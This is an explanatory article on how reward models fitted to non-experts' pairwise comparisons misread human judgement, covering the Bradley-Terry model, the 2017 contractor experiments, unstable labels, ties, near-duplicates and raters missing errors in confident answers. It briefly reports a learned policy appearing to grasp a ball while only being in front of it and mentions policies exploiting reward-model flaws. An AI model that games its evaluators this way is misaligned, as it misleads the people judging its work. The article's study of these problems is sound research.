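# How Non-Experts' Comparisons Are Misread When an AI Learns a Reward Model

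## How comparisons by non-experts become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People repeatedly choose the better of two outputs from the system. A program fits a scoring function, the reward model, to their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and language model developers still use it.

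The people making the choices are often contractors with no special knowledge of the task, and they may not know how the program will use their answers. Turning their choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the reward model can give high scores to things the judges never wanted, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not help.

### Rewards, policies and reward models

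Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things are going. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The agent reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it flips the switch at random. After many rounds, its policy is roughly to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

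The thermostat's reward fits on one line. Nobody can write one that simple for a robot that scrambles an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt at one often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. A person can still watch two attempts at the egg and point to the better one. But people can't supply every reward themselves, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues trained a second program to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

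That second program is the reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score. For a language model, the output is a whole response to a prompt, and it normally gets a single score whatever its length. For a robot or a game-playing agent, the output is a short stretch of behaviour called a segment, and its score is the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment. The procedure has three steps.

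1. Collecting comparisons. A judge sees two outputs and picks the better. In the basic form the record holds the pair and the choice, with nothing about the judge's reasons or how close the call was.
2. Fitting scores. A program adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as they can.
3. Training on the scores. Reinforcement learning runs as usual, with the reward model in the place of a written reward. A language model starts this step already able to follow instructions, and the developer subtracts a penalty that grows as its responses drift away from those of the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the reasons: the penalty keeps the system near a model known to be capable, preserves variety in its responses, and limits how far it can exploit faults in the scores.

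The second step is where an assumption about people enters.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, the program needs a choice model, a rule that links the scores of two outputs to the chance that a judge picks one over the other. Most reward models for language models use the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of outputs A and B. The chance that a judge prefers A is then

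$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. When the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick A or B. If A's score is higher by 2, the formula predicts that judges choose A 88% of the time, and if it is higher by 4, 98% of the time. The score difference can also be calculated from the judges' choices. If they choose A 75% of the time, the difference must be 1.10.

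Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, in a statistics paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) set out a rule for choices among any number of options, of which the two-option formula is a special case. Christiano and colleagues credit both works and compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings likewise gives the odds of one player beating the other. A score difference of 2 corresponds to about 350 Elo points.

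Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A higher than B by 2. If the judge picks A, the loss is 0.13. If the judge picks B, the loss is 2.13, and the scores are corrected by more. Now suppose a hundred judges compare the same pair and 75 choose A. The average loss is 0.69 at a score difference of zero and 0.63 at a difference of 2. It is lowest, at 0.56, when the difference is 1.10, the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds that a judge chose A, so the fitted scores reproduce the 75% rate at which judges chose A.

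Few pairs of outputs receive as many as a hundred judgements. Because the reward model is a neural network, it pools judgements of similar outputs, and it uses the same similarities to score outputs that no judge has seen.

The difference of 1.10 comes entirely from how often the judges disagreed; none of them reported that A was better by that much. A spelling mistake that every reader notices will therefore open a wide gap between the scores of two medical answers, while a wrong dose that only a pharmacist would catch opens none. If all hundred judges pick A, no finite difference minimises the loss, so the fit keeps pushing the two scores apart until some other part of the training procedure restrains it.

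The formula carries four assumptions:

- Each output has one score. Accuracy, tone, length and whatever else a judge cares about have collapsed into a single number, and that number stays the same whatever the output is up against. This makes strong predictions. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, they must prefer A to C 90% of the time, because the two differences of 1.10 add up to 2.20.
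- Only differences matter. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a positive score does not mean a good output. Two superb answers one point apart should also split the judges exactly as two dreadful answers one point apart do.
- Errors are random and independent. A judge who picks the worse output does so by chance, the chance shrinks as the gap widens, and one slip carries no information about the next. The formula has no room for systematic errors, the kind that lean one way. It counts them as preferences.
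- Judges are interchangeable. The same scores apply to everybody. When 75 of a hundred people choose A, the fit comes out the same whether all hundred lean mildly towards A or 75 are devoted to A and 25 to B.

Raheja and Pochhi report that real choices break these rules. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and judges differ in what they like. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. It can be useful even though people break its rules, but in practice it matters which departures distort the scores and which average out.

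### What contractors taught in 2017

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the first evidence that comparisons by non-experts could train modern deep-learning systems at an affordable price. Earlier researchers had trained systems from comparisons on a much smaller scale. Akrour and colleagues, for instance, asked for comparisons of whole runs rather than clips, and assumed a reward built from a few hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues tested their method on judges simulated with their own statistical model, so their tests did not show whether it would work with people.

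The 2017 experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots and the algorithm, gave them one or two sentences on the aim of each task, and showed them pairs of one-to-two-second clips. For Atari, they also asked each contractor to play the game for five minutes first. The contractors answered left, right, tie or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on an average pair. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded every "can't tell". The researchers modeled the choices with Bradley-Terry, adjusted to allow for a share of random answers.

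The agent practised, contractors judged clips of its latest behaviour, and the program refitted the reward model, all at the same time. This mattered because an improving agent keeps reaching situations that no judge has compared yet. To make good use of the contractors' time, the program trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

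Each of these tasks already had a written reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score the results. They also ran the same procedure with a synthetic judge, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward, so it never makes a mistake. Comparing the two shows roughly how much worse the agent does when real people make the comparisons.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one, depending on the task. Ant, a four-legged walker, learned better from human labels than from synthetic ones. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning well. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for standing upright, but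 it helped less.

The Atari experiments used 5,500 human labels per game, and the results were more mixed. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the synthetic judge's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which the experiment cannot separate: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in a few parts of the game.

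Human labels worked unusually badly in Qbert and unusually well in Enduro. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. Agents trained on synthetic labels eventually played nearly as well as those trained on the real score, but the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level. The researchers suggest this may be because Qbert clips, which last under two seconds, are confusing to look at. In Enduro, a driving game, the score rewards overtaking, but an agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any clip in which the car was gaining on another, so the agent trained on their labels got credit for getting closer. It did better than an agent trained on the actual score with A3C, a standard learning algorithm.

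The ranking on any one task, such as Ant, could be partly luck, because each human result is a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five. One of the researchers also supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, when time ran short. The broad finding seems more reliable than the individual rankings. Across a good number of tasks, people with a few minutes' preparation supplied enough information to learn from while judging less than 1% of what the agent did. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

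In the experiment most people remember, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, as they did for a two-legged robot that learned to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro car that learned to keep level with the traffic (about 1,300). So the behaviours that had no written reward, which are the ones the method exists for, were taught by people who knew exactly how the program would use each comparison. The contractors' results all come from tasks where a known score defined success and the instructions could state it.

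### A judge's mistake and a learner's misreading

A judge makes a mistake when they pick an output they would reject if they saw both clearly. Misreading occurs when the program misinterprets the judge's choice and so infers a reward that doesn't match the judge's preferences. Either error can occur without the other.

The Bradley-Terry model can recover a judge's values despite mistakes if the mistakes occur at the rate its formula predicts. Suppose a judge values A above B by 1.10 but picks B one time in four, so that 25 of 100 labels are wrong. The fitted difference is still 1.10, because the formula gives a 25% chance of error at that difference. More labels from the same judge only make the estimate more precise.

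Comparisons can be misread even when the judge makes no mistake. The contractors' instructions for Hopper, for example, put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre as the tiebreaker if two clips were "roughly tied". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot travels 10 units and stays low in clip A, travels 8 and stands higher in clip B, and travels 6 and stands highest in clip C. A careful judge who treats a gap of up to 3 units as a rough tie will prefer B to A and C to B on height, but A to C on distance, because those two are 4 units apart. The judge has followed the instructions exactly, yet no set of scores can rank B above A, C above B and A above C. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these three answers come out equal, which amounts to inferring that the judge has no preference among the clips and chose at random.

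Enduro can be seen as a case where a misreading happened to help. Contractors who favoured the car that was gaining on its rivals understood the game correctly, since a car has to gain on others to overtake them. But the reward model assigned reward to gaining as if it were part of the goal. This sped up learning in Enduro, but it would have been less helpful in a task where an agent can keep approaching something forever without reaching it.

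Non-experts' comparisons often have both faults. For example, a reader without medical training wants the correct answer to a question about a drug, but cannot tell which of two answers is correct and picks the one that sounds more assured. Many readers will make the same mistake. The fitted scores are then higher for answers that sound assured, as if readers wanted that tone for its own sake. Adding more such readers makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

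The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More time, clearer displays and better-prepared judges reduce mistakes, but they would not break the circle in the Hopper example. Breaking it requires changing the question or the choice model. Researchers use the term misspecification for the mismatch between the choice model a program assumes and the way people actually choose.

### Where human comparisons are still in use

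Comparisons are no longer as central as they were in 2023. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes them as one part of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. The model first learns to imitate good examples. Training on preferences shapes style and hard-to-quantify qualities, and reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards builds skill in areas such as mathematics and programming.

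The laboratories' own documents confirm that they still use human comparisons, but give little detail. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data-work platforms to help improve its models by "preference selection", along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card does not specify whether Anthropic uses the workers' selections to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, which then trains Claude. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for Gemini in its public summary of training data, and does the same for its open-weight model Gemma 4. The Gemini summary, whose wording is almost identical to that of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, does not state how much weight these data carry or who the judges were.

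People's comparisons are also used to grade finished models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Arena, a public site that has users compare two anonymous responses side by side and turns their votes into Elo-style ratings. In June 2026, the largest Gemma 4 model had a rating of 1451, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. By the usual Elo formula, this 57-point gap means users would prefer the leader's response about 58% of the time.

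Developers have good reason to leave judges out when a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a check such as "do the tests pass" returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. The guide recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, but concedes that this is mostly not possible for open-ended helpfulness, where learned reward models are still used.

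The other alternative is to use AI judges, language models that grade other models' outputs, but these often still depend on people. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes two ways to choose among plans for undoing damage an agent has caused. One is to have a language model grade the plans using a rubric, a written list of criteria, but the model then has to guess from its earlier training how much each criterion should count. The other is to have people compare plans under the same rubric and fit a reward model, which learns the weights from their choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines the two for long research reports. A program trained on human preferences between reports writes a rubric for each question, and AI judges apply the rubrics. People's choices still affect the result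 indirectly, and so would any misreading of them.

Sometimes a reward model replaces the human judges. For the experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the researchers took a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then simulated choices using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from its scores. They argue that the simulator is much larger than the models under training, so its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to real people. That may well be true of its preferences, but its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A learner that assumes the same formula therefore has the right choice model by construction, so an experiment of this design cannot show whether assuming the formula leads a learner to misread people.

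## Writing a question that judges can answer

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the judge already values one output more than the other. It allows for mistakes, but not for a judge who has no view. Such a judge still has to pick one, and the program records that choice like any other.

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before reward models existed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on that research in *Position* (2026) to argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before worrying about how to combine them.

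### Answers with no settled preference behind them

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964, Philip Converse described how people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that had little relation to each other. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results.

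A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Paul Slovic described the idea in 1995, drawing on experiments in which people chose A over B but scored B higher when they rated the two separately. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". Their answers partly reflect what they care about, but different wording might have changed those answers. The reader in the last section who picked the more confident of two answers about a drug had constructed a preference from tone.

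Judges can also interpret the same question differently. In psychological testing, a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. "Which response is more helpful?" may well lack it. One judge takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical enough to act on. Each judge may be consistent, so asking them again won't reveal the problem, though interviews might. The resulting disagreement looks like a real difference in values, but the remedy is to rewrite the question.

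### Asking the same judge twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The researchers used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted the two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs conflicted (19.9%), as did 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

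Both percentages are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, with 55% in conflict. In PluriHarms, similar prompts aren't always equally harmful. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt worse than the other. A judge who scored the worse prompt 20 points higher agreed with the researchers, yet still counts as conflicting. Such judges account for roughly 106 of the 240 conflicts.

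The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a cleaner test. In these pairs, 29% of the paired scores were more than 15 points apart, and 17% were more than 30 apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The effect on a reward model depends on whether these swings cancel out. On a question about reverse-engineering software, 22% of judges moved by more than 30 points between wordings, but the average barely changed (48.2 and 49.3). On the reactor question, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Recruiting more judges would average out the swings on the software question, but on the reactor question it would only make the 15-point effect of the wording more certain.

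Ghafouri and colleagues also read 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given conflicting scores to an identical response from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as inattention or confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. One judge gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably find that answer balanced or evasive.

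The 57% covers only answers that already conflicted, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are. It also depends on what the researchers could imagine a person caring about. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores. But the judge may have thought the greeting was fine every time, without knowing what score "fine" deserves. That judge might always prefer the same greeting to a rude one when shown the two together.

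Finally, they tested whether inconsistent judges change the verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each judge's scores varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that judge's scores. The half of the judges whose scores varied less rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, removing the half whose scores varied more flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

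Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judges lean towards leniency, but they measure the spread of scores across different prompts, not across repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose a theme's prompts run from mild to severe. A strict judge who gives every prompt 95 has no spread, while a lenient judge who gives 10 to the mildest and 90 to the worst has a lot. The lenient judge isn't less stable, and is arguably paying closer attention. Comparing each judge with their own scores elsewhere doesn't fix this, because the strict judge's low scores for harmless prompts widen their baseline spread. Strictness alone could therefore produce the result, and filtering would then replace a mixed panel with a strict one. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether it would be better.

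### Do comparisons have the same problem?

All of that evidence comes from ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task. But people are inconsistent when they compare outputs too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

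The Bradley-Terry formula can account for judges making the same choice twice on 68% of pairs. If judges have a moderate preference on every pair and pick their favourite 80% of the time, their two choices will match in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The choices will also match in 68% of cases if judges have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, so asking each question only twice cannot distinguish between these explanations.

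In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people compared AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This is better evidence that people forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked than for Wu's conclusion that judges construct their preferences when asked. Someone with a modest but genuine preference might also forget. The result does undermine the safeguard of asking judges to explain their choices, because a written justification is poor evidence that the judge had a reason when choosing.

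### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument: statisticians already have tools for handling erratic answers. A choice model can give each judge and each question its own error rate, as a later section describes, and might therefore account for any inconsistency in the data.

They reply that a single error term treats all kinds of bad answer alike, whereas a developer should discard a non-attitude, rewrite a question whose wording drives the answers, and keep a genuine preference. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which a standard noise model handles badly. The claim about leniency depends on the doubtful measure of spread. The first argument is stronger, although a modeller could respond with a mixture model in which some judges guess.

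But even that modeller couldn't tell a guess from a preference by looking at a single answer. The judge would have to answer the same question again, either repeated or reworded, and most datasets include neither. Repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per judge, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat.

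### Ratings or comparisons

A rating is a score for a single output, say from 1 to 10. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), comparisons are popular because researchers assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

Comparisons have the advantage of not needing a shared scale. In a small study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people graded an agent's behaviour. They used different numbers of grades, distributed them very differently, and often gave different grades to behaviour with nearly the same true reward. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

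Ratings can carry information that comparisons leave out, such as that both outputs are terrible. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues for combining the two, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is often easier to give than a comparison, but comparisons can be far better at ordering the leading candidates once those are known.

The choice of format matters partly because ratings and comparisons often disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The comparison didn't match the order of the ratings for 59% of 500 pairs. The higher-rated response lost the comparison in only 14% of pairs, and in the other 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

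Ordinary disagreement between people may explain most of this. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three other people's 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, their ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format may have lowered agreement little more than changing the judges does. Some individual cases do look like Slovic's reversals. In one, the people who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who rated them marked the denser one down for being dense and for straying from the instructions.

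The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 because they had too little human data. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and had people judge the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11 points and the rating-trained one by 5. When people gave ratings, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who both trains and tests on comparisons may see an advantage that would not appear with ratings.

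### Ties, "can't tell" and strength of preference

The contractors in the 2017 experiments could answer "tie" or "can't tell". For *PAWS* (2026), a method for training robots from comparisons, ten people had to choose one of two videos. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties but dropped them before fitting the reward model, although ties made up 31% of people's comparisons and 47% of GPT-3.5's.

These decisions can change the scores a lot. Suppose 45 of 100 judges prefer A, 15 prefer B, and 40 see no difference.

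| Treatment of the 40 undecided judges | Share for A | Fitted score difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| The program drops their answers | 75% | 1.10 |
| The program counts half a vote for each output | 65% | 0.62 |
| They must choose, and guess at random | 65% | 0.62 |
| They must choose, and all pick B because it is longer | 45% | −0.20 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the difference, because a pair that left most judges indifferent then looks as clear-cut as one that split them 75 to 25. Forcing a choice is harmless if undecided judges guess at random, but it can reverse the ranking if they rely on a cue such as length.

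Wu's experiments suggest that mistakes on close pairs are especially harmful. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, whereas reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is much harsher than the errors caused by a cue that sways some of the judges.

"Equally good" and "can't tell" also mean different things, especially from a non-expert. A judge who finds two answers equally good gives evidence that their scores should be close. But when a judge doesn't know which of two doses is correct, counting the response as half a vote for each would pull the scores together without any evidence. Discarding "can't tell" responses makes sense, but it leaves the decision to the judges who feel sure, and non-experts can feel sure of a wrong answer.

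Some researchers ask how strongly the judge prefers the chosen output. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) accepted any number from 0 to 1 instead of only "left, right or equal", and their simulated robots collected more reward. But those numbers came from a program that knew the true reward, so the result doesn't show whether people can supply them. The program also based each number on how good the better clip was, not on the gap between the clips, so two excellent clips that were almost equally good could produce a nearly maximal preference.

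More generally, the fit treats the strength of a preference as a probability. If a judge enters 0.87 in favour of A, the fitted difference is 1.90, the same as if 87 of a hundred judges had chosen A. A judge who is certain that A is slightly better has no way to express that.

Strength ratings can also be used to filter the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" judgements too unrepeatable to use, so it trained and tested its model only on the "much better" ones, which cut the data from 821 judgements to 291. This removed a lot of noise, but also the evidence that some answers were nearly as good as each other. The model predicted people's choices with 73% accuracy, but it was tested only on pairs where people had a strong preference.

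### Offering more than two options

Judges can give more information per minute if they see several outputs at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared a tool for judging groups of behaviours with a pairwise tool. Ten people used each tool for 21 minutes. The groupwise tool led to a better policy in seven sessions out of ten, and to 61% more reward on average. All ten had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, so non-experts might not benefit as much.

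The usual way of fitting scores to such choices has a flaw that pairs mostly hide. Luce's rule, the general version of Bradley-Terry, gives the chance that a judge picks output $y$ from a set $S$ as

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_y}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r_z}}$$

Dividing this expression by the same one for another output cancels the sum, so the ratio between the two outputs' chances does not depend on what else is in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

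Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show why this is wrong for text. Suppose people choose the word for their favourite pet, and half pick "dog" and half "cat". If "feline" joins the list, Luce's rule with equal scores predicts a third for each word, which would mean that some dog lovers switched to cats because of a new synonym. But "dog" should keep its half, while the cat lovers split theirs between "cat" and "feline".

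The same thing can turn a reward model against the majority. Suppose two-thirds of judges prefer answers of type Y, one-third prefer type X, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred type they get. Shown one X and one Y, judges choose Y 67% of the time, and the fit correctly puts Y ahead by 0.69. Now show them one X and three similar Ys. The Y supporters split three ways, so each Y gets 22% of the choices and X gets 33%. To reproduce those shares, the fit has to satisfy

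$$e^{r_X - r_Y} = \frac{0.333}{0.222} = 1.5, \qquad r_X - r_Y = 0.41$$

so it ranks X first. No judge made a mistake or changed their mind. With two Ys the scores would have come out equal, and every further copy of Y moves X further ahead. Training on these scores pushes the system towards the answer that only a third of people want.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for questions whose options come from the model in training. Given enough data, the majority's favourite type loses if its support among judges is smaller than its average share of the options in questions that include both types. Suppose 60% of judges prefer Y and the model already produces Y 80% of the time. With four options per question, Y makes up an average of 66% of the options in mixed questions. This exceeds its 60% support, so training drives the model to produce almost nothing but X. The model is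 at risk because it was already giving most people what they wanted. With two options per question, Y is always half of a mixed set, so it wins whenever a majority of judges prefer it.

The researchers reproduced the reversal with real text, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the judges, instructed to want a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. A reward model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 answers higher. A model trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher, and it predicted choices between pairs less accurately than a coin toss. The researchers used simulated judges and chose the mix of options to expose the flaw, so the test shows that the reversal can happen in a neural reward model, but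 not how often it does.

Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, breaking each choice among several options into pairwise choices. Whether this helps depends on what the judges provide. If they name only a favourite, and the program records that it beat every other option, then X beats any particular Y in 33% of questions and loses to it in 22%. X therefore stays ahead by the same 0.41. If they rank all four answers, the two-thirds who prefer Y place every Y above X. Each Y then beats X 67% of the time, and the pairwise fit puts Y first.

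Near-duplicates can distort the scores even when judges only see pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when the data cover every pair equally, the standard fit with a small penalty on large scores ranks outputs by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose 60% of judges rank A above both B and C, the other 40% rank it below both, and 75% of all judges prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57.5%, so A comes first. Now add a near-copy of C to the pool. A still wins 60%, but B has a second weak opponent and wins 63%. B moves into first place, even though 60% of judges prefer A to B.

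Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to outputs that resemble others in the pool, and they prove that this limits the effect of adding near-copies. In a trial with one prompt and language models as judges, the standard fit was significantly more sensitive to copies than theirs. The method needs a similarity measure that rates two outputs as close only if the judges value them similarly. For text, they suggest the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent meaning. Two prescriptions that differ only in dose might be very close by that measure, and a non-expert might not see a difference either.

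## Choosing judges and deciding what they are shown

A judge can understand the question, know what matters and still choose the worse output because they cannot tell what is wrong with it. They may lack the knowledge to spot the fault, as with two prescriptions that differ only in dose. They may lack the time, since even a claim that anyone could look up takes a few minutes to check. Or they may see only part of what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it.

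These judges answer sincerely, but they compare how the outputs look, and the learner treats their answers as comparisons of how good the outputs are.

### What an unnoticed error does to the scores

Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges value correctness at 3 and polish at 0.5. A plain correct answer is then worth 3 and a polished wrong one 0.5, a true difference of 2.5. Judges who notice the error choose the correct answer 92% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Judges who miss it think both answers are correct, so only the polish separates them, and they choose the plain answer 38% of the time. If 40% of judges notice, the share choosing the correct answer is

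$$0.4 \times 0.924 + 0.6 \times 0.378 = 0.596$$

and the fitted difference is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.596/0.404) = 0.39$.

| Judges who notice the error | Share choosing the correct answer | Fitted difference (correct minus wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 81% | 1.48 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 22.4% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 43% | −0.27 |
| 0% | 38% | −0.50 |

The fitted difference in score between the right and wrong answers shrinks quickly as more judges miss the error, because Bradley-Terry infers a large difference only from nearly unanimous choices. When one judge in five misses the error, the fitted difference is already two-fifths smaller than the true one. When fewer than about 22% of judges notice the error, the wrong answer scores higher.

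The same judges' choices between two correct answers accurately show that polish is worth 0.5 to them. Adding this to the 0.39 makes correctness appear to be worth 0.89, although the judges value it at 3. A system trained on these scores would give up correctness for polish at a rate that no judge would accept.

More labels make this worse in one respect, because they narrow the margin of error around a wrong estimate. With 100 labels and a 40% noticing rate, the estimate is 0.39, with a 95% margin of about 0.40 either way. With 10,000 labels the margin is 0.04, but the estimate is no closer to the true value of 2.5. At a 10% noticing rate, 100 labels still put the correct answer ahead by chance about 7% of the time, while 1,000 labels almost never do. Nothing in the data looks wrong either, because some score difference always reproduces the observed percentage for a single pair.

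The example assumes that polish doesn't affect whether judges notice the error. If a fluent or confident style also makes errors harder to spot, judges will notice them least often in the answers that benefit from that style.

### Experts and non-experts on the same outputs

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone has this effect. They had language models of the time summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, marked the errors in each response. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves, as stand-ins for experts. Leaving out refusals, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

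| Instruction on tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, while the workers found less than a third as many. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in the assertive responses. In the worked example, a rate that low puts the wrong answer ahead. Responses that people rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68.

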